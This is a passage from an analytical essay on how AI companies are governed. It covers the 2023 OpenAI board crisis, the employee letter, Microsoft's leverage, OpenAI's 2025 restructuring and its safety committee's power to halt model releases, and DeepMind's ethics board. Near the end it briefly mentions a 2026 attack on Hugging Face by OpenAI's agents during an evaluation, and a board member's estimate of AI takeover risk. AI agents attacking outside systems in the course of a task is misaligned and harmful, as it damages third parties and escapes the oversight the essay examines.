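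The first signatories took a risk, because the safety of signing depends on how many others sign. If only 50 people do, the board can replace them. The employee might lose her job and the unvested half of her equity, worth $1 million at the old price, while colleagues who refused to sign would keep their jobs and equity.

By the time the letter had 505 names on it, two thirds of the staff had signed. If they left, the company could hardly function, and the equity of anyone who stayed would be nearly worthless. If the board gave in, an employee who first saw the letter at that point would have her $6.4 million whether or not she had signed, but if she refused, she would be working for a chief executive whose return she had declined to support. Refusing no longer protected anything, so she had a reason to sign even if she was indifferent to Altman. A few hundred determined people could have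 been enough to bring in nearly everyone else, so the final count is poor evidence of how many employees strongly wanted him back.

Outside job offers also made it less risky for employees to threaten to resign. Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and that he extended the offer to employees who depended on US work visas. Those employees would otherwise have had the most to fear from losing their jobs.

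The Microsoft jobs were less secure than they sounded. Scott did not publicly promise to match everyone's compensation until Tuesday, after nearly all the staff had signed, and nothing was legally binding. Employees later told Business Insider that the threat to move to Microsoft had been a bluff. One said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft and called it the slowest of the big technology companies. Another doubted that Microsoft would have paid for the equity employees stood to lose.

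The directors may have suspected this, since a person close to the negotiations told the Financial Times on Monday that the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit. But that test would have been dangerous even if the directors were right about Microsoft, because Salesforce and other companies were also recruiting, and OpenAI could have lost many of its best engineers to them.

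### Later accounts and the terms for leaving

Some of the employees who spoke to Business Insider said they had felt pressure to sign. One thought Altman was not the best chief executive but pointed out that millions of dollars were at stake. Of those who refused to sign, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, has given the most detailed account. He also recalled pressure to sign. He agreed that the directors should resign but objected that the letter did not call for the new board to be independent, although it did ask for two independent directors.

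OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says the company told him it was for raising security concerns with the board, and that it had questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document with sensitive information, which he denies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, considers what it would mean if many of the employees who refused to sign the letter had left within six months. They may have disliked the company's direction or felt unwelcome. But if OpenAI was punishing them, he argues, many of the signatures probably came from people who were afraid to refuse. Aschenbrenner's disputed dismissal is not enough evidence to show which explanation is right.

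By September 2024, only 41 of the 702 people on a published list of signatories, about 6%, had left OpenAI, according to an analysis that Sherwood News reported. Loyalty to Altman and the wish to keep a very valuable job could explain this equally well.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them for life from criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, as Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* records. Days later the company released most former staff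 from the terms and told them it would not cancel vested equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

The terms could silence people even if OpenAI never enforced them. At the tender offer's price, the vested half of the hypothetical engineer's equity was worth $3.2 million. She would have risked all of it by resigning alone over a dangerous model and publicly explaining why, whereas joining 746 colleagues in demanding Altman's return helped protect it. The terms also affect the evidence about the letter, because until May 2024 a former employee who had felt coerced into signing it had a strong financial reason not to say so.

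### If the staff had seen evidence of danger

A board that was stopping a dangerous model could answer the employees' most specific complaint by showing them the test results. In 2023, late signatories could assume that the rest of the staff would leave whether or not they signed. If even a third of the staff, about 250 people, found the test results serious enough to stay, undecided employees could no longer assume that. The company might survive and its equity keep some value, so they would again have something to lose by signing. Safety researchers would probably be the first to decline to sign, and in 2026 some staff at AI companies did ask for slower development.

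Financial incentives would still work against the board. Even at $80 billion, an early figure for the tender offer, OpenAI's valuation was more than 60 times its annualised revenue, according to The Information. Investors were paying almost entirely for products that the company had yet to sell, so an indefinite halt to its best model could lower the share price as much as losing Altman. Even Emmett Shear, the directors' choice to replace Murati, said he was not "crazy enough" to take the job unless the board supported selling OpenAI's models.

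A short delay would cost the staff much less. The tender offer slipped from late 2023 to February 2024 and still closed at the full price. If directors said how long a stop would last, or which tests the model had to pass before release, they would be asking employees to wait for their money rather than give it up.

The directors would also have to produce their evidence early, since two thirds of the staff had signed by the time the 2023 letter became public. A majority might well sign anyway, especially if the executives disputed the tests or the stop had no end date. But it seems unlikely that 97% would sign if the staff had seen good evidence of danger, and undecided employees would have much less reason to join if support were not nearly unanimous.

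## Microsoft and the investors during the OpenAI crisis

OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had promised to hire them. Microsoft held 49% of OpenAI's operating company, as Tong, Hu and Godoy reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board and, as one of its executives later testified, "zero voting rights". Yet four days after the board dismissed Altman, he was asking Microsoft's leaders which new directors they could accept.

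Microsoft did have one formal power. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had put in most of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85%, which gave it a veto. Microsoft could have used the veto to block a merger with Anthropic, which the directors discussed that weekend. The veto apparently did not cover dismissing a chief executive or holding back a model. To influence those decisions, Microsoft had to rely on OpenAI's need for its money and computers.

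### Money, computing power and the licence

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, $10 billion of it in January 2023. By that November, it had wired only a fraction of the $10 billion, according to *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023). It was paying in instalments, with a significant part in cloud computing instead of cash. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022. Its revenue had since risen to about $80 million a month, but it was unclear whether the company could keep operating without Microsoft's next payments, according to *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023).

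OpenAI also trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres. It could not quickly move to another provider, because specialised AI chips were scarce worldwide and tens of millions of people used its products. Kahn points out that if Microsoft had cut off access to its computers, OpenAI might have been able to sue for breach of contract, but the damage would have come long before any ruling. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, wrote that the companies had agreed on the size of the supercomputers Microsoft must deliver, but that it was largely unclear what else OpenAI had secured.

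Microsoft had less to lose from a cut-off because of its licence. If the partnership broke down, it could keep running OpenAI's current models on its own servers, Albergotti reported. OpenAI's customers could therefore move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and keep using much the same models. The Decoder noted that some were already considering this by the Monday after the dismissal. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he had wanted access to the technology in return, according to GeekWire.

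The licence did not protect Microsoft indefinitely, because Microsoft still needed somebody to build the next models. It also left OpenAI's board with some power, since the board could cut off Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The company had publicly defined AGI as a system that matches or beats humans at most economically valuable cognitive work. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early. In November 2023, however, the directors were dealing with a dispute about honesty, and declaring AGI would not have kept their staff from leaving.

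### Microsoft's moves from Friday to Tuesday

Court documents show that Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was dismissed. Early reports had said Nadella got a minute's notice. Nadella testified that someone pulled him out of a meeting to tell him, according to *Microsoft CEO Says He Was Never Given 'Clarity'* (Howley, 2026). He thought a director should have contacted Microsoft beforehand, and he called the board's handling of the affair "amateur city", Courthouse News reports in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

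On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea to discuss. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft, like Lightcap, put the cost of taking on OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI over four years, but less than 1% of its market value of $2.75 trillion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion at the trial. The difference is about equal to the $4 billion that Lightcap's messages imply Sutskever's vested stake was worth, so the higher figure may include that stake.

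Early on Sunday, Scott emailed colleagues Microsoft's "best understanding" of the dismissal. He wrote that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over various issues (excerpted in Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). Executives who saw the dismissal as a quarrel between colleagues had little reason to defer to the board. That night, after the directors replaced Murati with Shear, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory inside Microsoft.

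The announcement sounded final, but Nadella soon told CNBC and Bloomberg TV that Microsoft was open to OpenAI's employees either staying or moving. He left the choice of chief executive to OpenAI's board. He also said that surprises were bad and that OpenAI's governance had to change, The Decoder reported.

On Tuesday Altman and the Microsoft executives discussed possible directors by text message. GeekWire later published many of the names. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that his reason was their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined in March 2024. Smith called the economist Larry Summers too risky, and Altman asked whether Microsoft could "live with it", but Summers still became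 a director.

Nadella told the court that the board could have ignored his suggestions for directors, and that Altman had started the discussion. The board did have that legal right, but in practice Altman was negotiating his own return and wanted Microsoft's agreement to the people who would oversee him. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

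### Microsoft's interest in stability

Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI and get a clear explanation from its directors, while preparing to hire Altman and others if necessary. But Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said Nadella's contacts with Altman and others at OpenAI were "instrumental in his reinstatement and in choosing a new board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

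Both descriptions can be accurate. Nadella told the court that a mass departure would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft", according to The American Bazaar. In his deposition he called hiring the staff "definitely not my preferred thing" but better than watching them join a competitor. In January 2023 Smith had given Microsoft's directors a projected return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, about seven times the money. Microsoft wanted OpenAI to keep working, but by late Sunday it had made it easy for the staff OpenAI depended on to leave, and after that it did not have to demand anything of OpenAI's directors.

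Most of the documents come from exhibits that Musk's side selected, and they may leave out messages that would make Microsoft look more restrained. But Nadella confirmed the main facts under oath.

### What the other investors could do

The venture capital firms had far less influence than Microsoft. Most of them had bought in through a $300 million purchase of employees' holdings in April 2023, which gave them a share of future profits but no control (Mathews, 2023, *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*). That money went to the employees who sold, and OpenAI was relying on Microsoft, not these firms, for its next payment.

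The investors started lobbying at once. Thrive Capital and Sequoia Capital contacted Microsoft and Altman over the weekend to discuss options, including removing the board, according to a Financial Times report that Unique Tokens republished as *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO*. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Thrive and Tiger Global were also working with Microsoft to bring Altman back. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had been an early backer, said publicly that he wanted Altman back at OpenAI but would support whatever he did next, according to The Edge Singapore. Oreskovic's log of the weekend includes a Forbes report of a plan to threaten lawsuits and have Microsoft withhold computing power.

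Some investors also threatened to pull out of the pending tender offer, which Kahn saw as their main source of leverage.

Microsoft's hiring announcement put these firms in a worse position than Microsoft. If OpenAI's staff moved, Microsoft would have the researchers, while the firms would hold claims on the profits of a company with almost no employees. Fortune pointed out that the firms could not even fund a new startup for Altman and Brockman if both men worked at Microsoft. So by Monday the firms needed Altman back at OpenAI, whereas Microsoft had an alternative.

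That day, sources told reporters that investors were taking legal advice about suing the board. One of Mathews's sources believed that several firms would share the cost, though it was unclear what they would accuse the directors of.

The investors' case would have been weak, because the nonprofit had no shareholders to whom its directors owed a duty. "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor," the law professor Minor Myers told Tong and colleagues. The investors had put their money into a limited liability company under the nonprofit. Such companies can narrow their directors' duties by contract, and the investors had already agreed to put OpenAI's mission first.

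Courts are reluctant to second-guess directors, which would also have weakened the investors' case. Paul Weitzel, another law professor, told the same reporters that companies are free to dismiss a visionary founder, as Apple did with Steve Jobs in the 1980s. A suit over a decision to hold back a dangerous model would probably have been weaker still. Investors could argue that dismissing Altman did nothing for the mission, but holding back a dangerous model is clearly something the mission required.

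The staff's threat was far more urgent than the possibility of a lawsuit, and the board gave way on Tuesday, before anyone had sued. Still, even a weak lawsuit can frighten directors, who face legal bills and months of questioning.

### The same pressure against a stop decision

Microsoft's hiring offer would have been useless if employees hadn't been prepared to take it. If OpenAI's directors had halted a model and most of the staff had accepted their reasons, Microsoft would have had few people to hire. The investors' threat to abandon the tender offer also worked only by making employees anxious.

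When the staff wanted to leave, Microsoft's offer was a greater threat to the board than one from another company. Salesforce could match an engineer's pay, but Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's current models. A team that left OpenAI because its directors had halted a project might have started similar work at Microsoft fairly soon.

Microsoft could have delayed money or computing power regardless of what OpenAI's staff thought. Withholding training computers would have put little pressure on a board that had paused training, since the pause would have left them idle anyway. Slowing the computers that ran ChatGPT would have hurt OpenAI much more. Delaying the money Microsoft had not yet paid would probably have worked better against a board that withheld a finished model, because OpenAI would have been losing expected sales just as it needed cash. Either move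 would have risked a lawsuit from OpenAI and damaged a supplier whose technology Microsoft used in parts of Windows, Office and its programming tools.

There is no good evidence that Microsoft threatened either in November 2023. Forbes described a plan among investors, and on the Saturday Lightcap told staff that Microsoft "remains fully committed to our partnership". The directors could see the danger without a threat. But according to The Irish Times, neither investors nor employees had persuaded them to back down by the end of Monday, so Microsoft's control of the computers was not enough to make them give in immediately.

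The licence matters most for a withdrawal, because Microsoft could have kept running a copy of a model after OpenAI took it away from its own customers, without having to change the directors' minds. The Deployment Safety Board had not prevented Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. To withdraw a model completely, OpenAI's board would have needed Microsoft's cooperation or a contract that required it.

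Microsoft had also put more ordinary commercial pressure on OpenAI. Murati testified that Altman had said OpenAI had to reach its $100 million revenue target to keep Microsoft investing. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella when he would like a paid version of ChatGPT to start, and Nadella answered "sooner is best". Neither man was discussing a dangerous model, but an executive who asks his largest investor about launch dates would find it awkward to announce an indefinite delay and may put off raising a safety problem that would require one.

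### How later agreements changed Microsoft's leverage

The crisis made Nadella less willing to pay for OpenAI's growth. Altman had asked him for billions more that autumn, but Nadella changed his mind after Altman's dismissal, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder. OpenAI looked for other sources of money and computing power. In January 2025 the companies ended Microsoft's position as exclusive cloud provider (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership*, 2026).

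Microsoft's old veto became valuable later in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the change. Microsoft consented in an agreement that also gave it a longer licence. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms that October, and Microsoft announced further changes in April 2026.

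| | November 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power | From Microsoft | From any provider, with a promise to buy a further $250 billion from Azure | From any provider, with Microsoft as the primary cloud partner |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Excludes future models once OpenAI's board declares AGI | Runs through 2032 and covers models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Runs through 2032; no longer exclusive |
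| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, but an independent panel must verify it | No further change announced |

Microsoft can no longer shut OpenAI down by withholding computing power. Six days after the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. Since April 2026, OpenAI has also been free to sell all its products through any cloud provider, although the products must normally appear on Azure first.

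Microsoft's licence has become harder for OpenAI's directors to escape. They can no longer end Microsoft's access to future models by declaring AGI. A declaration also would no longer stop OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, which continue through 2030 up to a cap that The Information put at $38 billion. Withholding a model from the public may not keep it from Microsoft, because the October 2025 terms count models meant only for internal use as research. Microsoft has rights to that research until 2030 or until a panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. For models built after AGI, the licence requires "appropriate safety guardrails", but the published terms do not say who decides what is appropriate.

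Microsoft also has more to lose from a stop than it did in 2023. According to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of the total and more than Microsoft earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. Much of OpenAI's spending on Azure depends on people using its models, so withdrawing a popular one could noticeably reduce Microsoft's sales within a quarter. OpenAI has promised to buy $288 billion of computing from Microsoft and Amazon under the two 2025 contracts alone, and it presumably has to pay even if its directors take a model off the market.

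## OpenAI's board and legal structure since the crisis

Since November 2023, OpenAI has replaced almost all of its directors and changed its legal form. Investors still have no vote on who joins the board, and a committee that does not include the chief executive can now halt the release of a model. But the 2023 directors also had ample legal power. The new structure is an improvement only if it gives directors better information and makes their decisions harder to reverse.

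### The new directors

When Altman returned, OpenAI's board had three members. Adam D'Angelo had kept his seat, and Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, had joined him. Taylor had replaced Greg Brockman as chair. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review. Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, became directors at about the same time. Brockman returned as president but did not rejoin the board.

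Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the board in June 2024, and Zico Kolter joined in August. According to OpenAI, Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works mainly on AI safety and on testing how robust models are. The board had lost its only AI researchers when Sutskever and Brockman left, so Kolter's appointment meant it again had a member who could judge test results himself.

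Neowin listed nine directors in October 2025, including Summers and the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. Summers had left the board by June 2026. In July OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their arrival to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government, joined in September. That makes eleven directors, of whom only Altman works for the company, compared with three of the six directors in 2023.

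### The Safety and Security Committee

The board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Taylor led it, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Because Altman was a member, the chief executive was helping to review his own company's safety practices.

OpenAI changed its safety committee in September 2024. Altman left, and Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. Kolter is still chair, and Inside Philanthropy lists D'Angelo as a current member. Christiano joined in September 2026. Nakasone and Seligman were still OpenAI directors in June 2026.

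The committee has used its power to delay models. In *Musk v. Altman* testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is much better evidence than anything from before the crisis, when directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance may only mean that the delays were short and did little commercial harm. Kolter also testified in May 2026, before OpenAI's larger pauses that August.

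### The conversion of October 2025

OpenAI wanted ordinary shares that it could sell to investors and give to staff. Its first plan would have sidelined the nonprofit, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware rejected it, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. Both officials supervise charities, and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters and charitable assets in California.

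Under the plan they accepted, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the shareholdings on the day the deal closed, when the company was worth about $500 billion.

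| Holder | Share | Approximate value | Say over the company's directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | Appoints all of them and can remove them |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | No vote on appointments |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | $235 billion | No vote on appointments |

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. It holds all the Class N shares, which are the only shares that carry the right to appoint directors.

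It is less clear who can remove directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain concluded that the Foundation's right to remove directors was not exclusive, but JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes both powers as exclusive in its summary of Delaware's terms. If stockholders could remove a director who had voted to stop a model, they could not install an ally, because the Foundation would choose the replacement, but they could still make the remaining directors nervous.

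Some critics thought the Foundation had sold its rights too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites an argument by Zvi Mowshowitz that a fair deal would have left the Foundation with more than half the shares. OpenAI replied that the Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

A bigger stake could also make the Foundation less willing to stop a model, because the Foundation loses money when the company loses value. Under the old structure, a nonprofit director who halted a model would mostly have put other people's money at risk. Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If withholding a model took 5% off OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, roughly ten times the minimum it had planned in March to spend over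 the following year.

### What OpenAI agreed with the two states

OpenAI signed the California memorandum on 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general set out her terms in a Statement of No Objection. Almost every condition in one document has a counterpart in the other, according to a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

The most important condition in the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. The rule is part of the company's certificate of incorporation and also binds the Safety and Security Committee. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, so OpenAI's directors are in a stronger position if they want to withhold a model.

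However, the rule is narrower than what it replaced. Before the conversion, the mission came ahead of profit in everything the company did. Now it comes first only on "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those words. A director could also sincerely argue that the mission itself requires releasing the model, because OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to make sure AI benefits humanity, and staying ahead takes revenue. Nothing in the rule forbids this reasoning, and a court would find it hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial pressure.

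The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. A contract between the two must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A member who distrusts a test result therefore does not have to prove that the model exceeded a threshold.

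This wording clearly covers withholding a model, but it is less clear about other kinds of stop decision. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so its approval right probably extends to a training run or to internal use, but the memorandum mentions neither. An executive who wanted to keep an experiment running could argue that the right doesn't apply because no model is being released. The memorandum also doesn't mention withdrawing a model that customers already have.

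Other conditions protect the structure. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or to create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, any weakening of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that Delaware must also receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

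These terms guard against investors much better than against OpenAI's own directors. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares or reduce the committee's powers. It must notify the states, which gives them time to go to court but no veto. OpenAI does not have to notify either state before it releases a model, whatever the committee thinks of it. Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials quarterly, but OpenAI could release a model between meetings.

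### The committee against the failures of 2023

In 2022 Altman told the directors that a safety review had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one. That would be hard to repeat now, because the people with the final say are directors and know what they approved. This change is probably the biggest practical gain since the crisis.

The committee still depends on the company for information. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives whatever information that board receives, but executives largely decide what that is. The Foundation can also demand free access to the company's research, models and employees, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's judgement prevails. With a few engineers of its own, the committee could use this right to run its own tests or question the people who built a model. But its members are part-time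 directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court in the Musk case that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety", which suggests that he does not expect the Foundation to do much checking.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 could show how reliably information reaches the committee. In late June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee before the attack. If nobody did, the committee had no chance to use its approval right when that could have prevented the harm. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

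The committee can act without the chief executive's consent, which is another change from its first months. Enforcing its decision against him would be harder. If Altman released a model that the committee had refused to approve, the Foundation could sue under the contract or replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. But the full Foundation board would have to approve either step, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board. Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman together are one vote short of a majority. The board could also vote to narrow the committee's powers after notifying the states.

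Investors cannot outvote the committee, and the safety rule gives directors a good defense against a lawsuit. But OpenAI's employees can still resign together, as they threatened to in 2023, and no agreement with an attorney general could stop them. They now own ordinary shares with no limit on the gains, so a long halt might cost them more than it would have then. A stock market listing would increase the pressure, because the share price would react to any halt within minutes. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing, which is expected in 2027 or sooner, according to press reports.

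### The critics and OpenAI's reply

When the states approved the conversion, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony about the two delays is some evidence against his claim, but it is thin because the delays are undescribed.

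The overlap between the boards is a more serious problem. Both states gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI met this condition about six weeks before the deadline by appointing Christiano. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, calls this the bare minimum. The criticism is fair, because directors who sit on both boards and vote at the Foundation to overrule the company are overruling a board they also sit on, with the same colleagues. The states' main remedy is yearly training on the two sets of duties.

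Several directors also have business interests that stopping a model could damage. Drawing on documents from the Musk trial, *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI, and Not For Private Gain reports that the banks run by Vélez and Vince are significant OpenAI customers. There is no evidence that any of these interests has affected a safety decision. D'Angelo's stake is the most awkward, because he sits on the committee and a long pause in training could reduce OpenAI's demand for chips. OpenAI's board decides which of its own directors count as independent.

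OpenAI says it overlapped the boards to "avoid fragmented governance", and OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Critics underrate this argument. The outside directors of 2023 failed partly because they knew too little about the company and its staff, and a Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders could easily have the same problem. But Kolter and Christiano already observe the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI could have had more directors do the same, which would have given the Foundation board most of the same information and avoided most of the conflict of interest. OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked what would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

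Christiano's appointment is OpenAI's best reply so far. The OpenAI Foundation said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and he is one of them. On the day he joined, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Two months later, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now," according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He is the kind of director the board lacked in 2023, but he has one vote on the committee, and the committee's written power to halt releases may not cover research on algorithms.

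### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit was dismissed as untimely, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission by turning itself into a business. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, Fortune (2026) reported. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", according to Michigan Public (2026).

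The trust claim had a three-year time limit, and Musk sued in 2024. OpenAI argued that the clock had started long before 2021, since Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. According to the Daily Journal, the judge had twice refused to end the case early on this ground because the two sides disagreed about the facts. The jury agreed with OpenAI, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Law360 noted that it also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

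The verdict gives OpenAI's directors no guidance on how far they may put profit ahead of the mission. It also exposes a problem for anyone trying to enforce a charity's purpose, because a company can drift from its mission in small steps over several years. A donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to show, but by the time the change is obvious, it may be too late to sue.

That leaves the attorneys general as the most credible enforcers. California's memorandum has no end date and can be terminated only if both sides consent. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. California is already investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. An attorney general can punish OpenAI for ignoring its committee or ask a judge to order it to comply. But somebody outside the company would first have to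 learn that the committee had objected, and OpenAI does not have to publish the committee's decisions.

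## Google and DeepMind: a parent company and its AI laboratory

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and holds all the votes. It appoints the people who run the laboratory, pays the staff, owns the models and the computers, and can merge the laboratory with another unit or break it up. DeepMind's head can delay a model for as long as Google's chief executive agrees. If they disagree, the head of the laboratory can argue, resign or speak out, but has no vote. OpenAI's directors gave way in November 2023 even though they had no owner above them. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI and not its parent, so it had to work through the staff, whereas a parent company can give orders directly.

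DeepMind's founders worried about this before they sold the company, and they spent years trying to get round it.

### The 2014 sale and the ethics board

Google paid roughly £400 million for DeepMind. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, turned down a higher bid from Facebook, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Google promised them that it would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that it would set up an ethics and safety board. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board.

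In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that Google and DeepMind had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built under the ethics board's control. Neither company published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepMind's founders could have enforced it.

The board achieved very little. DeepMind declined to say who sat on it. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, its first meeting was in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and left Musk thinking the exercise was worthless. He helped found OpenAI that December, so Google had a fair reason not to show DeepMind's plans to outsiders like him, but it could have chosen outsiders with no stake in a rival. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) notes that by 2021 the ethics board that was to review DeepMind's work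 consisted mostly of Google executives.

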